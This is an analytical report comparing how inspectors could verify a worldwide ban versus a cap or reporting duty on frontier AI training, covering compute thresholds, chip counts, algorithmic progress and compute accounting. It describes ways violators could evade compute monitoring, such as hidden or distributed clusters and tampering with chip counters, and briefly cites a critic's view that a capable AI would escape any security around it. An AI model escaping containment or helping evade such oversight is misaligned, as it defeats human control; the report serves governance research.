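# Verifying a total ban versus a cap on national frontier AI development

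## The two designs and what inspectors must confirm

An international AI laboratory would be a joint project by several states to develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. No such laboratory exists, and proposals for one differ on what other labs would be allowed to do. Under a monopoly, only the international lab may train frontier models, so inspectors must confirm that nobody else in the world is training them. Under coexistence, national and corporate labs continue to operate but must either keep what they train below a size limit or report it, so inspectors check the sizes and the reports. Both designs need inspectors because the states do not trust one another enough to rely on promises.

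### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers run the model over enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. During inference, which comes afterwards, the model produces outputs for its users and the weights stay fixed. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that inference costs are spread across countries and grow with the number of users, whereas training takes one massive, concentrated outlay regardless of how many people will use the model.

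Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors specialized for the arithmetic that models need. Operators install thousands of them in data centers, buildings with enough power, cooling and networking for many chips to work on one task. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The same chip can train a model one week and serve users the next, so inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how the chips are used.

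Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rough estimate needs only four quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of that peak actually reached × seconds of running time

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent of that peak perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in about two months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the same figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is 10,000 times his figure for the company's earlier GPT-2. He calculated that if the trend held, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, on tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing 5 gigawatts, about as much power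 as a city of a million people.

Outside monitoring is conceivable because frontier AI development is so large in scale. Belfield adds that very few companies supply the hardware. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three firms, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the argument would fail if scaling stopped yielding gains, algorithms came to need much less compute, or developers found ways to spread one training run over many places. Any of these would weaken both a monopoly and a coexistence regime, since both set their limits in FLOP.

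### A monopoly and its exemption

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the monopoly design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) MAGIC would be a single, highly secure facility, or possibly a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs. It would be the only organization in the world allowed to train models above a certain amount of compute (the ban line). Below that line, work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue.

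Each signatory would order the cloud providers on its territory, the companies that rent out computing power, to refuse any training run above the limit. The signatories would then verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that domestic enforcement needs no new monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' runs. That is plausible for developers who rent, but a company that trains in its own data centers has no outside provider to refuse the run, and a government that breaks the ban in a state facility is unlikely to report itself. For those cases the proposal offers a directory of chips, export controls against states that do not join or do not comply, and a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose AI counterpart might need physical access to data centers.

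Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower threshold, above which developers would face closer monitoring, reporting and regular audits by their own government. Even this ban would therefore require some developers below its limit to report. Both thresholds would fall over time, as better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how to enforce the ban, so MAGIC is good evidence of what a monopoly would forbid but offers little on whether anyone could verify compliance.

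*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, pairs MAGIC with a global compute cap on everyone else, so that the consortium could study powerful systems without getting pulled into a race. Miotti also co-wrote a draft treaty for such a cap. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a compute threshold, by civilians and armed forces alike. They would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, under a procedure that would have to allow for checking declared sites and detecting secret ones. Beyond that, states would only promise to negotiate, first over a protocol for independent evaluators inside each state's borders and then over an agency to enforce the treaty.

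The draft treaty does not define "large concentration", although that phrase determines which buildings inspectors are told about. It also prohibits running a forbidden model as well as training one, so inspectors would have to check which model was being used for inference.

The draft has no clause that exempts an international lab such as MAGIC, and one critic argued that it should not add one. The case for a compute cap, in this view, is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether the builder is a company, an army or an international body. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is surely harmless, the critic said, states will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure crossing it is harmless, then it is not safe for MAGIC to cross it either.

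Hausenloy and colleagues have a partial answer. Their lab would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and would move up only after showing that these were safe, stopping if it could not. The critic would reply that a sufficiently capable system would escape any security people put around it. Inspections cannot settle that dispute, because it depends on how hard AI is to control. Inspectors would search the rest of the world for forbidden frontier development whether one frontier lab is permitted or none. If one is permitted, they would also have to check that its stored models and its staff's knowledge do not leak into a forbidden national program.

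### Joint labs beside national ones

Abecassis and colleagues, several of whom are from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, propose a joint lab belonging to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have considerable AI resources but can't build a frontier program alone. By their figures, the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. States outside the two leaders can import American or Chinese models and become dependent, or limit their use of AI and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the bridge powers could build competitive models of their own by pooling chips, researchers and data.

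Under this plan, American and Chinese labs continue as before. The blueprint argues that the partnership is feasible and that its members need it to protect their sovereignty, but neither claim limits anyone else's training. The blueprint helps explain why a state might want a share in an international lab without wanting a worldwide ban. The cap or reporting duty would have to come from elsewhere.

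Belfield's proposal is closer to a regime with inspectors. He describes four institutions. The first is domestic regulation, under which companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and in time a regulator might demand a risk assessment or approve each run in advance. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports, and later inspections should match those reports. The second is an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, which would harmonize the national regimes and monitor them. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier runs with companies.

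Most of this is a reporting duty. Requiring advance approval would bring it closer to a cap, because a regulator that can refuse a run can also limit its size. The design also might not remain coexistence. In the later phases of Belfield's plan, the joint project absorbs the remaining projects and then seeks agreements with adversaries. Once it includes every allied frontier project, the alliance would have a monopoly among its own members while rivals still ran their own labs, and inspectors would face different rules inside and outside the alliance. Belfield expects building these institutions to take years or decades.

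### Two texts with no monopoly lab

The more detailed work on verification comes from plans without a monopoly lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a probable cause of human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt advanced AI development everywhere, including in any joint project. The researchers' reason resembles the objection to MAGIC's exemption. They argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

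The agreement would ban training above an upper threshold. Training runs between that threshold and a lower one would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities, track newly made ones and monitor what the chips do. Existing models would stay in use, so the coalition would first have to establish whether a chip is doing inference or training. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Evidence about such research would come from interviews and whistleblowers.

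The plan by Scher and colleagues is the closest there is to a detailed inspection plan for a monopoly, because a monopoly requires the same search outside the lab. It doesn't address how outsiders would monitor a lawful frontier program inside the lab, or whether states that have given up their own programs would tolerate one. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though new capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

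AI 2040: Plan A follows the other design, in which national labs keep working under joint inspection. The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026. The plan is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together and postpone superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI capability grows fast in the early 2030s, pauses in the middle of the decade at the level of a human genius while researchers work on alignment, and then spreads in millions of copies. The two states track 98.5 percent of chips in audited data centers, which the plan calls "whitesites", using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes about ten years before hidden computing power becomes feasible.

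Plan A is relevant to coexistence as MIRI's draft is to monopoly. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to keep widespread, lawful, large-scale AI work within agreed bounds. But the plan has no international lab, and its tracking rate comes from a scenario, not a trial. Semafor found some of its measures against cheating "pretty far-out" and its politics more so. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan has an alarmed president compel laboratories and negotiate reciprocal inspections, although American labs and data centers are private property, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the owners' claims. A monopoly would face the same obstacles, and they would probably be harder to overcome, because it would close frontier programs that Plan A only supervises.

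Some readers of Plan A objected that researchers who remain free to publish might find an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. Defenders replied that most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, and that the plan includes measures to slow that progress. The dispute is unresolved. If the objectors are right, then under any rule stated in FLOP, an inspector could confirm every count of chips and operations and still miss the danger.

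### Four rules and four questions

Of the differences between the texts, only the rule that binds the national operators matters for verification. There are four main candidates for that rule.

| Rule | What national operators may do | What inspectors must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, national AI chips removed | Nothing that needs a large stock of AI chips | No such stock exists outside the international lab |
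| Ban, national inference allowed | Run permitted models; train only below the ban line | No national chips, declared or hidden, are at work on a training run above the ban line |
| Cap | Train frontier models up to a stated size | No run exceeds the cap, including runs that an operator splits over time or between sites |
| Reporting duty | Train models of any size | Every run above the reporting size has a declaration, and the declaration is true |

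Suppose inspectors enter a national data center and find 20,000 H100s that have been training one model for two months. By the estimate above, they have used roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rule allows no nationally held chips, finding them is enough to establish a breach. Under a ban that allows inference, inspectors must show that the chips are being used for training, which the operator will deny, and that the run exceeds the compute threshold. Under a cap, the operator will admit the training, and inspectors must establish the model's total training compute, including any it received earlier or in another building. Under a reporting duty, inspectors compare what they found with the operator's declaration, and if the two match, there is no breach, however large the model.

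A ban line and a cap both set a number of operations that a national lab may not exceed. They differ in what labs may lawfully do just below that limit. A ban line lies below the frontier, so large-scale training outside the international lab is itself suspicious. Under a cap, national labs routinely train frontier models, and inspectors who detect a large training run learn only that the lab is operating. A cap set low enough becomes a ban, which changes what inspectors have to look for.

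Removing the chips would make the inspectors' job simplest but disrupt everyone else the most, since ordinary AI services would have to come from the international lab or end. None of the texts goes that far. MAGIC exempts narrow systems, and MIRI's draft consolidates chips but allows them to run existing models. Both fit the ban that allows inference. Both also allow some monitored or reported training below the prohibited level, so their inspectors would do some of the work of a coexistence regime as well. Belfield's domestic rules begin as a reporting requirement. Plan A resembles a cap, at least while its pause holds development at an agreed level. Hidden chips threaten all four rules, but finding them is the inspectors' whole job only under the rule that removes the chips.

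### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have adopted none of these rules internationally. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue about AI. In nearly identical official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for communication about AI incidents. The quoted wording doesn't limit training, require the countries to declare chips, or provide for inspections.

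In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that even the channel would first require both governments to have domestic systems that make big AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Such a channel would resemble a reporting duty, but it would cover accidents and attacks rather than training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

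The White House accord of September 29 comes closer to verification, but only within one country. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The outside auditor provides a real check on whether a company's safeguards work as intended, but nobody has to measure training compute or look for undeclared runs, so a company could comply with every clause while training a model of any size. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.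 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing" and that a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described no way to verify this in the remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license, as the country tries to build its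 own. This is a problem for Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which offers access to imported chips in return for accepting inspection, because that access is worth less to China as it becomes better able to supply itself.

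## From a training threshold to the size of a violation

A treaty that reserved frontier training for one international laboratory would still need a threshold for training compute, as a cap would. Universities and companies train small models every day, and inspectors need a rule that separates this work from the training the treaty forbids. The word "frontier" does not set a fixed limit, since it only means the most capable models of the moment. Drafters would have to set the threshold low enough to keep everyone outside the laboratory away from the frontier.

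The training threshold also determines how large an operation inspectors have to find, because a violator needs fewer chips to exceed a lower threshold.

### Where the proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement and finds that only four state a compute threshold. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) has the lowest ban, on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training above a chosen limit, and mentions a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

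| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires approval, registration or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No firm figure | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |
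| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP per second, regulated above 10^18 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP per second, regulated above 10^17 |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's 10^18 come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition for the Pause Button. Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite. They cite 10^25 as an initial ceiling found in regulatory proposals, above which a training run would receive closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may have intended a prohibition, but the proposal does not set one at that level.

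Two of these prohibitions would have worked as caps. By one estimate from late 2025, the largest training runs then took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 is twice as high, so national labs could have kept training frontier models under it. Only a limit well below the frontier, like MIRI's, would give an international lab a monopoly. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.

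Even under MIRI's ban, the treaty's technical body could authorize training runs above the threshold for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Inspectors who found a very large run would therefore have to check whether it was authorized and whether the operator was training the model it had described.

Crossing a threshold is not necessarily a breach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which development above a compute threshold requires rigorous oversight, including audits of the models and of the developers' information security. Inspectors would use such a threshold to decide which labs to visit.

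The last column of the table concerns computing infrastructure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) separate limits on possessing it from limits on training compute. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the limit in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,000 chips, and Aguirre's limit, which applies to running a model, corresponds to about 100,000. In MIRI's draft, the limit on clusters supports the limit on training. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, because so few chips would take impractically long to reach 10^24 FLOP.

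### How many chips a violation needs

Rearranging the earlier estimate of training compute gives the number of chips that a run requires:

N = C / (p × u × t)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, p is the peak number of operations per second for one chip, u is the share of that peak reached, and t is the running time in seconds. For an H100, p is about 10^15. If u is 0.4 and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs about 320 chips, and the number of chips needed rises in proportion to the threshold.

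Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The table combines those figures with the formula.

| Training run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | $100 million |
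| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | $1 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | $10 billion |

Only a few very large companies and rich states could afford the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but any government and thousands of firms could afford them for a run of 10^24. A violator who rents chips needs less than $10 million, since MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars. A building for a smaller run is also harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that open satellite methods work down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is between the second and third rows.

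These figures are rough, and a violator would choose the conditions. A 10^24 FLOP run takes only about 80 chips if the violator can wait a year, but nearly 1,000 if it has to finish in a month. Developers also increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed above. At 50 percent of that higher peak, about 130 chips finish the 10^24 run in 90 days. A violator who spread the chips over many small sites would probably need more of them, because they would run less efficiently. Inspectors who wanted a margin of safety would have to plan for facilities several times smaller than the ones in the table.

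The treaty also has to define which operations count. Scher and colleagues count the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the total by changing formats. Their definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best training settings. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people examined and discarded. Suppose a lab trains ten candidate models at 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and keeps the best one. Under Aguirre's rule the total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, well within his limit of 10^27. Counting all ten gives 2 × 10^27, twice the limit, so two inspectors with identical records could reach opposite findings if they used different counting rules.

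For a hidden facility, N is the number of chips the violator has to obtain and conceal. A national lab under a cap already owns its chips lawfully. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and the lab has 32,000 H100s, it can reach the cap in 90 days and exceed it by continuing the same run. This takes no extra hardware, so a count of the lab's chips would not reveal the breach.

### Why the line has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, through better algorithms, better data and better training methods. If the amount needed falls by a factor g each year, then the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is:

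T = log(C₁ / C₂) / log(g)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^24 after about 4.2 years. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10^24 FLOP would by then permit that model. To keep forbidding the same capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold at the same rate, and the number of chips needed for a violation would fall with it.

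The speed of the fall is in dispute. The standard figure of about 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from large datasets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to put models and tests on one scale, so that it could compare models that had never been run on the same tests. Its estimates were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

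MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster rate. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. The analysis estimates this fall at 16- to 60-fold a year by fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows the first stage.

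Critics consider this an overestimate. They argue that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Later models also tend to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and part of their scores may come from extra computation during inference, which training compute doesn't include. One of the critics still agreed that 3-fold is too low.

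*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, takes a position between the two. It estimates the decline at several-fold a year, possibly ten-fold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^24 | Chips needed one year later for a run that took 32,000 |
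|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 10,700 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5,400 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3,200 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2,000 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 540 |

The range of estimates matters more for verification than any single estimate. Inspectors have several years to adapt if progress is 3-fold a year, but at 16-fold a training threshold can be out of date before the treaty enters into force. MIRI imagines that its agreement would take effect one to two years after publication. At 16-fold, two years of progress would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as capable as one that had earlier needed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the size of the largest runs of late 2025, so a ban meant to keep models well below that frontier would allow models close to it.

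Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate hides. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the 3-fold annual rate. Inspectors might get little warning of a similar discovery. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

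Limits on compute might themselves slow algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't have just scaled them up from small experiments. The team relied on a literature survey and some small-scale tests, so the finding is suggestive at best. If it holds, a low ban threshold would deprive researchers outside the international lab of the compute they need to make the most important discoveries, whereas many would still have it under a cap near the frontier.

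A monopoly would still have one such laboratory, with all the compute it needed. Its discoveries would help a hidden project as soon as they leaked, and the better the lab's work, the smaller the hidden project could be. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by halting frontier development everywhere.

Somebody must also have the authority to change the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and tracks results on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the threshold, keeping a large safety margin because the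 tests are imprecise. Under MIRI's proposal, monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give the technical body similar evidence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold for extra duties from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, while the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months. A domestic regulator who wants to supervise only the leading models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but a treaty that forbids a particular capability has to lower it as that capability takes less compute to achieve.

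Lowering the threshold would hurt different people under a cap than under a ban. Under a cap, national labs would have to accept smaller training runs every year. If the limit fell 3-fold annually, a lab with an allowance of 10^26 FLOP would be limited to about 3 × 10^25 a year later. Governments might prefer to leave the cap unchanged and accept more capable models. Under a ban, the threshold would fall towards the amount of compute available to ordinary users. At the same rate, it would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

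### Why existing models need a separate line

Developers have openly released the weights of many large models, so a violator can train one of these models further instead of starting from scratch. This post-training takes far less compute than the original training, because the weights already contain the results of that training.

A single threshold works badly for models that have already been trained. If inspectors count only new operations, a violator could take a released model trained with 10^25 FLOP and add nearly 10^24 more without breaking a 10^24 limit. If they count all the operations ever used to train the model, any further training is a breach, even a hospital's small adjustment for its own records. Scher and colleagues therefore treat all training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training and prohibit it above 10^23 FLOP. They accept that no treaty can stop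 people from using weights that are already public, but they think it can prevent large modifications.

By the formula above, a run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 32 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Scher and colleagues defend their draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s partly by arguing that such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of peak speed. On the same assumptions, it would reach the post-training threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The very largest models would be hard to retrain in the memory of 16 chips, but smaller ones would fit. The limit therefore protects much less against modifying existing models than against training new ones.

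According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, rather than setting a numerical threshold. This rule is more closely tied to the danger and could catch an effective modification that uses little compute. However, inspectors would have to test the model before and after the change, because they couldn't establish a breach from records of chip use.

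Under a monopoly, the post-training line would also protect the international lab's secrets. Someone who stole the weights of its best model would have skipped nearly all the compute that the ban line controls. Under a cap, a stolen or released model gives the violator a smaller advantage, because national labs may legally train comparable models.

### The dispute over 16 chips

A reader objected that MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters was too low. The largest training runs take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the reader reasoned, and 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need nearly 2,000 years to match one. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued that the treaty could allow larger clusters. The reader proposed that a hidden cluster should need about 50 years to reach the frontier and, assuming a tenfold improvement in algorithms, calculated a limit of 64 H100s.

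MIRI's researchers replied that most of the disagreement comes from the training threshold. They measure the cluster against 10^24 FLOP, while the reader used a threshold 500 times larger. They also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which doubles the speed of each chip.

The reply's arithmetic is sound. The cluster limit comes from the same chip formula, with the time set at two years, so a higher training threshold would justify a proportionally higher cluster limit. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would permit unmonitored clusters of about 1,600 H100s. The weakest step in the objection is its allowance for a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, that allowance would be used up in about two years, very early in a 50-year period.

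MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and it gives that ignorance as a reason to set the line low, at 10^24. In 2025 its researchers did not consider frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense but thought they might be close. They also wanted a margin for progress made while governments negotiated. No measurement would settle the disagreement between them and a reader who thinks the danger is further off.

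Another critic, worried about enforcement, thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 at full speed can do that much computation in about 27 hours. Nobody could police a limit that low, so the critic wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. MIRI acknowledges that larger runs are easier to notice but gives this little weight. It admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and says only that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might notice it.

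MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an evader could train one model on thousands of small groups of chips linked over the internet, each below the limit. In April 2026 MIRI expanded the definition of a large cluster to also include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's own simulation, the change forces such an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost.

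### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The parties want to forbid dangerous capabilities, and training compute is only a rough guide to them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, points out that factors other than compute affect how capable a model is, and factors other than capability affect how much risk it poses. Some harmful models could therefore fall below a compute threshold, and some harmless ones above it.

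Drafters use compute anyway because they can set a limit on it before training starts. A lab can estimate a run's total in advance, but it learns what a model can do only after building it. MIRI considers this decisive, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They also considered memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, but found both too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger.

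Researchers can use "scaling laws" to predict how much a model's prediction error will fall as developers use more compute for pre-training. But they can't use these laws to predict at what error rate a model could, for example, do AI research without human help, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI suggests that solid predictions might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress on both. A ban combined with research restrictions would therefore make compute a more reliable measure of capability. Under a cap with open research, the same number of operations would produce a more capable model each year.

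Restricting only research on algorithms would not be enough to prevent this. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. MIRI's draft covers methods of selecting and generating data, but it only partly limits improvements in data quality. Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ansari lists this among the ways around existing compute thresholds. If an international lab sold access to its models, customers could use the outputs to train national models that stayed below the ban line.

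## Checking a cap or a reporting duty at declared data centers

The European Union already has a reporting duty that a coexistence treaty might adopt. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Act normally treats such a model as a systemic risk, and its developer must assess the dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer supplies the compute figure, and the Commission can demand documents and test the model but has no readings of its own from the chips.

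In the United States, state law sets the current reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. In both states, the threshold only determines which developers have these duties, and each developer works out for itself whether its training exceeds the threshold.

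According to Ansari, a federal executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. In Ansari's view, the order showed that a government can administer such a duty, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to lie. Ansari also compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all three rely on compute figures from developers. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect an unreported training run.

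Self-reporting does not replace outside verification, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief describes an arrangement in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies confirm the notification before granting access. The cloud companies' usage records provide a check on the developer's figure, but if a customer split a run among several companies, each company's records would be accurate but cover only part of the run. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would catch a split run only if somebody added up the counts from all the companies.

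### Balancing the books

Inspectors can compare the work that an operator declared with the work that its chips performed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how a treaty could use this method, which they call compute accounting. Their study is a RAND working paper that draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it has not yet been formally peer reviewed. They prefer tracking compute to tracking electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space.

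Verification begins with a register in which every owner of a large stock of AI chips declares how many it has and where they are. Baker and colleagues do not consider a list of individual chips strictly necessary, but it would make later checks easier, since inspectors could compare the chips in a building with the list. An operator might put one chip's label on another, so it helps if inspectors can identify the chip itself. Researchers have distinguished individual Nvidia chips of the same generation by tiny differences in timing. They also confirmed a server's location to within 44 kilometers by measuring how long signals took to reach it.

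Inspectors also need to measure how heavily the registered chips were used. An H100 already contains counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari warns that an operator can access these counters through the chip's firmware, because Nvidia built them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Power meters are available now and show when a building is busy, but on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

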